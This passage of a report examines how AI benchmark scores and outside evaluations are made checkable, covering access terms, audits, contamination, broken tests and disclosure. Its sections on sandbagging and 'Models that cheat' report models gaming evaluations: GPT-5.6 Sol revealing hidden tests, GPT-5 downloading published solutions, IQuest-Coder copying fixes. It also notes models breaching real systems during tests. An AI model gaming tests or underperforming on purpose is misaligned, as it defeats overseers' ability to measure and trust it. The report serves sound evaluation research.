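| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | The researchers | The researchers | University and research grants | Nobody, for public models | The researchers |

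All six run their own tests. They differ mainly in the last three columns, and the answers can vary widely even for one organisation, as they do for METR.

### Money, access and the right to publish

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supply access and tokens, the units used to meter a model's use. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. METR could therefore probably afford to buy the public access it receives from the labs, but it would still depend on them for access to unreleased models.

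METR labels each of its risk assessments by whether the company took part. Of the 22 on its page, 19 were done in partnership with the company. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, whose weights anyone can download.

A partnership can give the lab control over what an evaluator publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account, but they can't tell how many other evaluations a lab didn't approve.

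A lab's right to approve publication could distort the public record even if the lab never changed a word. Suppose half of all outside evaluations are unfavourable, and a lab approves every favourable one but only 40% of the unfavourable ones. About 71% of the published evaluations would then be favourable, even though each one could be accurate.

METR does criticise its partners in public, though. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size and to the questions' wording and lack of detail. Earlier METR research had found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

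Government evaluators don't need the labs' money but depend on their cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so readers of the cards may see only some of the findings.

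CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 without needing an agreement with DeepSeek, because the model's weights are public. But CAISI has a different conflict of interest, because it is part of the US government, which wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Using the same method for every model reduces this concern. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a recent CAISI evaluation, probably this one, that used controlled harnesses, fixed token budgets and hidden tasks, and reported what the runs cost.

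CAISI combined the results with an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. In the simplest version, an AI model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))). It succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, and about 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. The method can compare models that attempted different mixtures of tasks, provided enough tasks overlap. It still gives a single number for each model, which can hide that a model is strong at mathematics and weak at security.

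Evaluators also need to be independent of one another for their results to count as separate evidence. Costa assembled 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, and 52 of them came from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. A fault in METR's tasks could affect all 52, so Costa doesn't count them as independent replications. The 71 findings are a selected sample, and METR's share could be much lower in the wider literature. Still, more METR results would do less to confirm a trend than results from a similar programme with different tasks and staff.

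### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator who uses the public API tests the model customers can buy, with its safeguards on, and doesn't need anyone's approval to run the test or publish the results. But the evaluator can't start before launch, usually can't read the model's private reasoning, and has to send the test questions to the lab's servers. The evaluator also can't tell whether the lab's own score came from a different checkpoint. A lab could in principle recognise an evaluator's account and serve it a better model, so it makes sense to repeat some runs from an ordinary account.

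Early access under a confidentiality agreement solves some of these problems. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and a version without the usual guardrails. A model may deliberately do worse than it could, which is called sandbagging, and a tester who sees only the answers may mistake this for inability. In November 2025 OpenAI explained that the chain of thought can help testers find sandbagging.

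Early testers can't be sure the company will release the model they tested. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. That is better than early checkpoints alone, because the released o3 differed so much from the preview. An evaluator can check for a later change by rerunning part of the test through the public API after launch.

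Open weights give an outsider more control than either kind of API. The evaluator can keep an exact copy, run private questions on its own machines, remove safeguards and train the model further to see what it can do. Anyone can repeat the test years later on the same copy. But an outsider can't tell from the weights whether the test questions were in the training data, or whether the lab used the same model for its published score. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick but had entered a different model on Chatbot Arena.

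Someone working inside the lab could examine the records behind a score, including failed runs, discarded checkpoints and searches of the training data. Only this access can show how many attempts a lab made before choosing the result it published. However, an insider has limited time and can miss problems outside the agreed scope, and a company that wanted to deceive them could withhold records.

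### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step scale, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an outside audit deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. They consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.

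AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the organisation as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

The scale is about safety and security, but it also helps with benchmark scores. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might accept the lab's word that it had supplied the checkpoint behind the launch table. An auditor further up would compare the stored model with the test logs and interview the people who ran the test. Most outside reruns use the public product, so they rely less on the lab's word than the lower-level audit would, but they also reveal less about how the lab produced its own figure.

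System cards don't give readers a reliable account of what outside testers found. Brundage and colleagues write that the public can rarely learn the exact test conditions or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Most outside assessments use only public information and products. Labs that grant more access usually do so under private contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Cards sometimes include unwelcome results, such as Sequitur Research's in the GPT-6.2 card, but these don't show what other cards omit.

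Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms meant to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to be able to set their own measures, not just confirm the company's. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

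Some of the proposal's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, which could gain work or influence if auditing spread. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, but the proposed limits would restrict these organisations too. The paper's four categories of risk include unintended behaviour, such as errors from an unreliable model. An auditor might therefore check a capability score that supported a safety claim, but would have no obvious reason to check one that only helped to sell the model.

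### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some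 details of model architecture.

METR can also describe what sort of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish without approval. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosafety group SecureBio make narrow assessments and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

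OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Organisation | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
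| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms protect unfavourable findings to some extent. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Disclosing the refusal is much better than saying nothing, but readers may learn only that Apollo's evidence has a gap.

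Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

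Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. That seems right, because employees don't normally work under these restrictions. He also suspected that Goodfire's role resembled contract work for OpenAI. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An evaluator has an incentive to please a client that might buy it, even if it has turned down one approach.

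None of OpenAI's four assignments includes checking its launch benchmarks. Transluce comes closest because it examines evaluations, but those evaluations test alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's terms are broader, so METR could presumably look at the records behind a benchmark table if it thought they mattered to risk.

METR has already received benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models and interviewed researchers, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. In a November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR used the scores as evidence of the pace of progress, which is different from checking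 how Anthropic had produced them.

McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence it can't see. The test conditions for a public benchmark score would seldom need the same protection.

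### Audit laws and the White House accord

State legislators have also taken up auditing. Illinois' SB 315 concerns annual audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. Neither targets the benchmark scores labs publish at launch. Even if annual audits covered those scores, they would come too late for most buyers. Google, for example, announced two flagship models, Argon and Carbon, within four weeks. Buyers could use a register to identify an auditor, but they would still need to know what the auditor examined.

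A federal law could also replace state rules. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. According to his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposed broad federal preemption in a second essay on pacing AI development and listed five elements he thought legislation should contain at a minimum.

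Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. Those assessors don't check launch scores, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think the accord requires such checks.

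### Can outsiders do the work?

Some security specialists doubt that small teams can examine a large AI company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

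Krell's objection is convincing for an audit of everything a lab does, but checking one launch table is a much smaller job. Google's table for Carbon had 17 rows, and a few people with access to the logs could probably check a sample of the rows in the weeks before a launch. Reruns cost more on agentic tests, but a run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 costs a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with METR's $71 million in commitments. The cost is a bigger obstacle for a university group that wants to test many models several times each.

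Outside reviews can also be slow. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and its two reviews of the August report in October and November. By then a company may have released another model. But METR published a summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. An evaluator can prepare a fixed test in advance but can't review a company's argument until the company has written it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit should list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and should expire when those conditions change.

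A lab can withdraw voluntary access, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests after its models got into real computer systems during evaluations, and had resumed them by the end of August, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports. The pause protected other people's computers but stopped outsiders from measuring an ability that had just caused harm. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. Standard access terms would help, as would keeping some tests that need only the public API.

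The labs have reason to worry about leaks, since outside evaluators may learn about unreleased models or security flaws. According to its 2026 post on confidential information, METR marks documents and channels with six levels of confidentiality, restricts access to sensitive projects even among its own staff, and trains new employees with mock questioning. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

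These risks justify limiting who sees model internals, but not refusing to let outsiders rerun ordinary benchmarks, which exposes nothing secret except an unreleased model's answers. OpenAI has offered some testers zero data retention, which ARC Prize requires, to protect the evaluators' hidden questions.

Outside evaluators may also get weaker performance from a model than its developer can. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, sending a prompt as if from a user. Such a test can underestimate a model that works best with tools over many steps. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, which should reduce this problem.

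A developer doesn't always get higher scores from its model than outside evaluators do, as the RE-Bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest. A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities may delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so a lab has less reason to pursue one than a high score on a benchmark that helps sell the model. Extra effort by outside evaluators is therefore most valuable on tests for dangerous capabilities, where they also depend most on the lab to provide a model without safeguards.

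## Can a score that others reproduce still be wrong?

An evaluator who reruns a benchmark usually reuses the lab's tasks and grader, so any fault in them affects both scores. A close match shows that the measurement is consistent, but not that the benchmark measures what readers think it does, such as skill at fixing software.

A score on SWE-bench Verified may be reproducible and still wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the 500 tasks were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. In September Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in an independent run by Vals AI, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. OpenAI may have judged some tasks too harshly, and a strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. But the model may also have remembered the answers, and running the same test again wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

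### Contamination

Public test material gets into training data easily. Many labs train their models on the code and release notes of the open-source projects behind SWE-bench.

A model can benefit without memorising a whole solution. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't explicitly mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task, in which the model recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI counted 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. They are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, though some successes may have been good guesses.

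Testers can look for contamination by writing new tasks of the same kind after a model's training has ended. If the model does much worse on the new tasks, its training data may have included the old ones. Testers can also split an existing benchmark by date, or compare scores on public and hidden tasks, as ARC Prize does. These methods all assume that the two sets of tasks are equally hard. Testers can check this by running an older model, trained before either set existed. If it does equally well on both, and a newer model does better on the older set, contamination is the likely explanation.

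Comparisons like these can easily miss a small effect. Suppose a model can solve 70% of tasks unaided and remembers the fix for a tenth of the old ones. It will score 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100, or 73%, on the old tasks. With 500 old tasks and 500 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so the three-point gap would be statistically significant less than one time in five. A gap that size is often enough to change the order of models in a launch table.

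To test directly for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 was given the human fix and could have leaked it, one model judged how much new detail each reply contained, and a second checked the strongest cases for leaks from GPT-5. All three tested models reproduced human fixes or exact wording from the task descriptions for some tasks. In one case, Gemini reproduced details of both when given only the task's identifier.

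OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered. It says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but doesn't say how much more likely. The experiment is good evidence that three companies' models had seen some of the test, but nobody can use it to work out how many points to subtract from their scores.

A model card would reveal contamination only if the lab had looked for it and published the results. An outside run on the same tasks would reproduce the inflated score. Transcripts helped reveal contamination in the Django task because GPT-5.2 mentioned the release in its reasoning, but they would not reveal it if a model wrote down a remembered fix without comment.

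### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping a test secret prevents contamination only if the labs don't have it. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI presented o3 and its record score on the benchmark. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned the company.

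In January 2025 the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors, for fear of leaks. According to The Decoder, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the statements. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly, though the contract allowed it to tell contributors that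 an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admits that it should have told them more systematically.

In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters answered that a lab can benefit without training on them. It could run the benchmark on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, which its rivals couldn't do. This would inflate the score in the same way as picking the best of many checkpoints, but the selection would be repeated throughout development.

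The holdout set gives only partial protection. That January, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI hadn't yet verified OpenAI's claim of 25% for o3, although he personally believed it. The economist Paul Romer wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that the planned set wouldn't provide one, because OpenAI would have the problem statements. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to solve the problems in advance, but it could afford to hire mathematicians to work through 50 of them.

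Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. If a model solved about 25% of the other 250 problems, its holdout score would have to be about 13 points lower for the gap to be statistically significant. Epoch AI's lower score for the released o3 didn't settle the question either, because OpenAI had changed the model.

Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark on the page where it reports scores. A model can evidently score highly without that access, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first that June. The access may still have helped OpenAI's models.

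Epoch AI has since built a different kind of test, described in *About FrontierMath*. It consists of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer can check. Since nobody has the answers, no sponsor can receive them early.

Reruns and transcripts show what a model does, but not whether its developer had the test while building it. Only documentation could have revealed OpenAI's access, and either company could have disclosed it in a sentence.

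### Broken tests

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found 82 of them (59.4%) faulty. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the issue didn't mention. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a solution that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those the issue described. In one of these tasks, the human programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the model is given a description of only one.

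The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict, but not tests that let bad solutions through.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, and CAIS moved its public dashboard to Pro as well. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). A human review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates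 that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

This time the faults could raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. METR similarly found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the successes must have been on broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these successes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories.

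OpenAI has an interest in both audits because its own models compete on these tests. When it gave up SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic held the record at 80.9%. OpenAI also chose the tasks for that audit from those its own model had failed, so the faults it found were mostly ones that had lowered its score. But it also reported contamination in its own models, and in July it had to retract its own advice. Anyone can confirm the faults by looking up the public tasks it describes and comparing the issues with the tests. However, an auditor with no model in the ranking, working from a random sample, would better estimate how common the faults are.

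Epoch AI has no model of its own ranked on FrontierMath, although it has funding from OpenAI. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the 12 June outcome of the full review, in which Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

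If a third of the problems had wrong answers in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch AI's posts. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics each could do. A chart that joins old scores to new ones would exaggerate progress, because part of the rise comes from the corrected answers.

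The errors lasted 19 months even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. Secrecy probably contributed, because keeping the problems out of training data also meant hiding them from thousands of readers who might have noticed a mistake.

Readers can find these faults if they have the transcripts, the task and the tests, since they can then see a correct patch fail because of a function's name. A careful model card or an outside run would not have exposed them. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes logs on the 12 public problems, which let readers check how it runs the test but not whether its answers to the other 326 problems are right.

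### Models that cheat

Even when the tests are sound, a model may pass them without doing the task. This happened so often with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 that METR couldn't produce a reliable score.

METR was measuring Sol's 50% time horizon. To do this, it gives a model software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating in Sol more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

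The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

An example shows why the figures are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. Without cheating, it solves two and fails two, and it cheats on the other six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester excludes the six attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success.

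None of the rules is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Dropping such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

The choice also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

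A second tester with the same tasks and an automatic grader might well get the same inflated result, because the grader checks only whether the tests passed. Documentation helps if it states the rule on cheating and how often cheating occurred. Finding the cheating requires reading the transcripts or searching them with software. METR believes that the wording of the prompt can influence how often a model cheats.

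IQuest-Coder, the model that looked up the human fixes in its test environment, came from IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant. IQuestLab released it on 1 January 2026 and claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. A blog review dated three days later, *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), reports that IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the environment. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, a difference of 26 tasks.

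*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 76.2% but mentions neither the first score nor the correction. It also lists identical scores for two versions of the model on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. This may be a copying error, so the corrected score would also benefit from an outside check. The model was trained on sequences of code changes from public projects, the kind of material SWE-bench consists of. The report describes removing overlaps with common benchmarks, but if any fixes slipped through, cleaning the test environment would not remove what the model had learned from them.

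An outside run would have reproduced the 81.4% if it used the same outdated environment, but not if it used Epoch AI's cleaned one. Reading the transcripts was the quickest check, because IQuestLab had published them and outsiders could see the model looking up the fixes. If IQuestLab had published only the score, it would probably have gone uncorrected for longer.

### What benchmark keepers owe the reader

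A lab can describe its own run in full without knowing how many answers in a benchmark's private answer key are wrong. The benchmark's maintainers are responsible for finding that out, and for telling readers who paid for the test and who has seen it. After the FrontierMath episode, Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsors and data access to the public, and to contributors before they take part. Maintainers should also refuse contracts that let a sponsor hide its role, because a disclosure that needs the sponsor's permission may come only after the first scores are in the news.

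Keepers should publish an estimated error rate, based on a random sample of tasks. Even a small, inexpensive sample can reveal a serious problem. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, the chance that 20 random tasks are all sound is less than one in a thousand. But broken tasks are hard to recognise. Three developers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, including the broken ones. Reviewers can't easily foresee every correct solution that a test might reject, so keepers should review the tasks again after strong models have attempted them, starting with those where several models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong. They should also check some of the passes, because reviewing only failures would miss tests that are too lenient.

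When maintainers correct a benchmark, they should give the new version a number, keep the old one available and retest earlier models. Epoch AI did this for some models when it released the second version of FrontierMath. It also published a dated list of how many problems it had corrected or removed in each tier.

To limit contamination, OpenAI recommends putting test files behind a password and including a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the files out of their training data. It also advises model developers to run extra contamination tests when a benchmark uses public data. Hidden tasks need an independent reviewer with access to the answers, because the public can't check the tasks for errors.

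The maintainer of an agent benchmark should decide before testing how to count cheating, and should publish the share of attempts affected. If the score changes with the counting rule as much as Sol's did, readers need to see the score under each rule, or a plain statement that the benchmark can't measure the model.

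## What must a lab publish to make its claim checkable?

Benchmark maintainers can tell readers how reliable a test is, but only the lab knows how it ran its model. Anyone else needs some of that information to repeat the run, and more of it to show that the lab's score is wrong or unfair.

### What a second party needs

To repeat a run, a tester needs the same model and tasks, so the lab should publish a dated model identifier, the benchmark version and a list of any tasks it left out. It should also publish the prompts and the harness code. A written description of the harness is a poor substitute for the code because the writer has to guess which details matter. The remaining settings to publish are the reasoning effort, token and time limits, tools, web access, active safeguards and grader. If the grader is a language model, the lab should publish its prompt too.

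Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the number of tokens in some software and the number of words in others. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, with the same L.

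A rerun rarely gives exactly the same score, so the lab should publish the number of runs and an error bar. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Results for each question allow better estimates of the uncertainty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty, often measure this uncertainty more precisely.

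Someone who suspects a mistake also needs the model's answers. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the official records of HELM, Stanford's evaluation project. On one reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. On another test, the two runs had used different examples because a software change had reordered the data. A reader with only the total scores could not have found either cause.

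For agents, the transcript of each attempt serves the same purpose. CAISI, which is part of NIST, found that GPT-5 had solved a hacking challenge by downloading a published solution. NIST counts three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3 on Cybench, a test with only 40 tasks. CAISI now suggests that evaluators use AI tools to help review transcripts for cheating, and that benchmark designers standardise what agents may do.

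An outside evaluator can't learn some facts by rerunning the test. Only the lab can say how many checkpoints and harnesses it tried, how it chose among them, what it did to keep the test out of the training data, and where it got its rivals' scores. It should also say who ran the test, who paid for it, what the run cost, and what it has changed since publication.

### One claim rewritten

The bare claim is "model X scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified". With invented details, a checkable version could read as follows:

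> x-2026-11-03, the version we sell through our public API, solved an average of 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (80.0%). Our own staff ran the test five times between 5 and 7 November 2026, with one attempt per task, and the model solved 396, 404, 399, 405 and 396 tasks. The standard error of the average is 0.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval for similar tasks is 76.5% to 83.5%. The model ran at high reasoning effort, with up to 1 million tokens per task and our normal safeguards on. It could run commands and edit files but had no web access, and we deleted each project's later history. We used version 2.3 of our harness, which is public along with its prompts. We graded the answers with the benchmark's own tests and counted timeouts, refusals and cheating (11 of the 2,500 attempts) as failures. We used other coding tasks to choose this checkpoint from four, and tried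 no other harness on this benchmark. The training data included public code from the 12 projects. On 200 comparable tasks written after training ended, the model solved 74%. The five runs cost $5,200 at list prices. Model Y's 78% comes from its developer's launch post and was measured with a different harness. Transcripts, results for each task and a log of corrections are on our website.

This takes a little over 200 words. Each field would have settled, or at least narrowed, a real dispute about some other score:

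| Added field | Dispute it would settle or narrow |
|---|---|
| Dated model identifier | Whether the Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena was the model people could download |
| Benchmark version and subset | Whether OpenAI's scores on 477 tasks were comparable with Anthropic's on 500 |
| Harness code and prompts | Why Anthropic got 65% and Epoch AI 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond |
| Reasoning effort and limits | Why OpenAI's 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was above the leaderboard's 83.4% |
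| Attempts, runs and error bars | Whether Grok 3 beat o3-mini on the AIME |
| Safeguards and refusals | Whether safety filters explain Claude Fable 5.1's 40.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against a claimed 52.6% |
| Tools, web access and project history | Whether IQuest-Coder had earned its 81.4% |
| Grading and the rule on cheating | Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 |
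| Selection rule | Whether OpenAI reran tests to get better figures for GPT-6 Astra |
| Contamination check | How much models gained from remembering SWE-bench fixes |
| Cost | Whether the o3 preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 cost $4,560 or $20,000 per task |
| Source of the rival's score | Why GPT-5.6 Sol has 28.8% on AutomationBench in one launch table and 18.1% in another |
| Log of corrections | Why Claude Fable 5.1's mathematics score went from 87.8% to 78% and back |

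A full statement can also make a claim look weaker. Model X scored six points lower on the newer tasks. That gap could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3.6 points, or the model may have memorized some of the old fixes. A lab that publishes only the 80% score avoids having to explain the gap.

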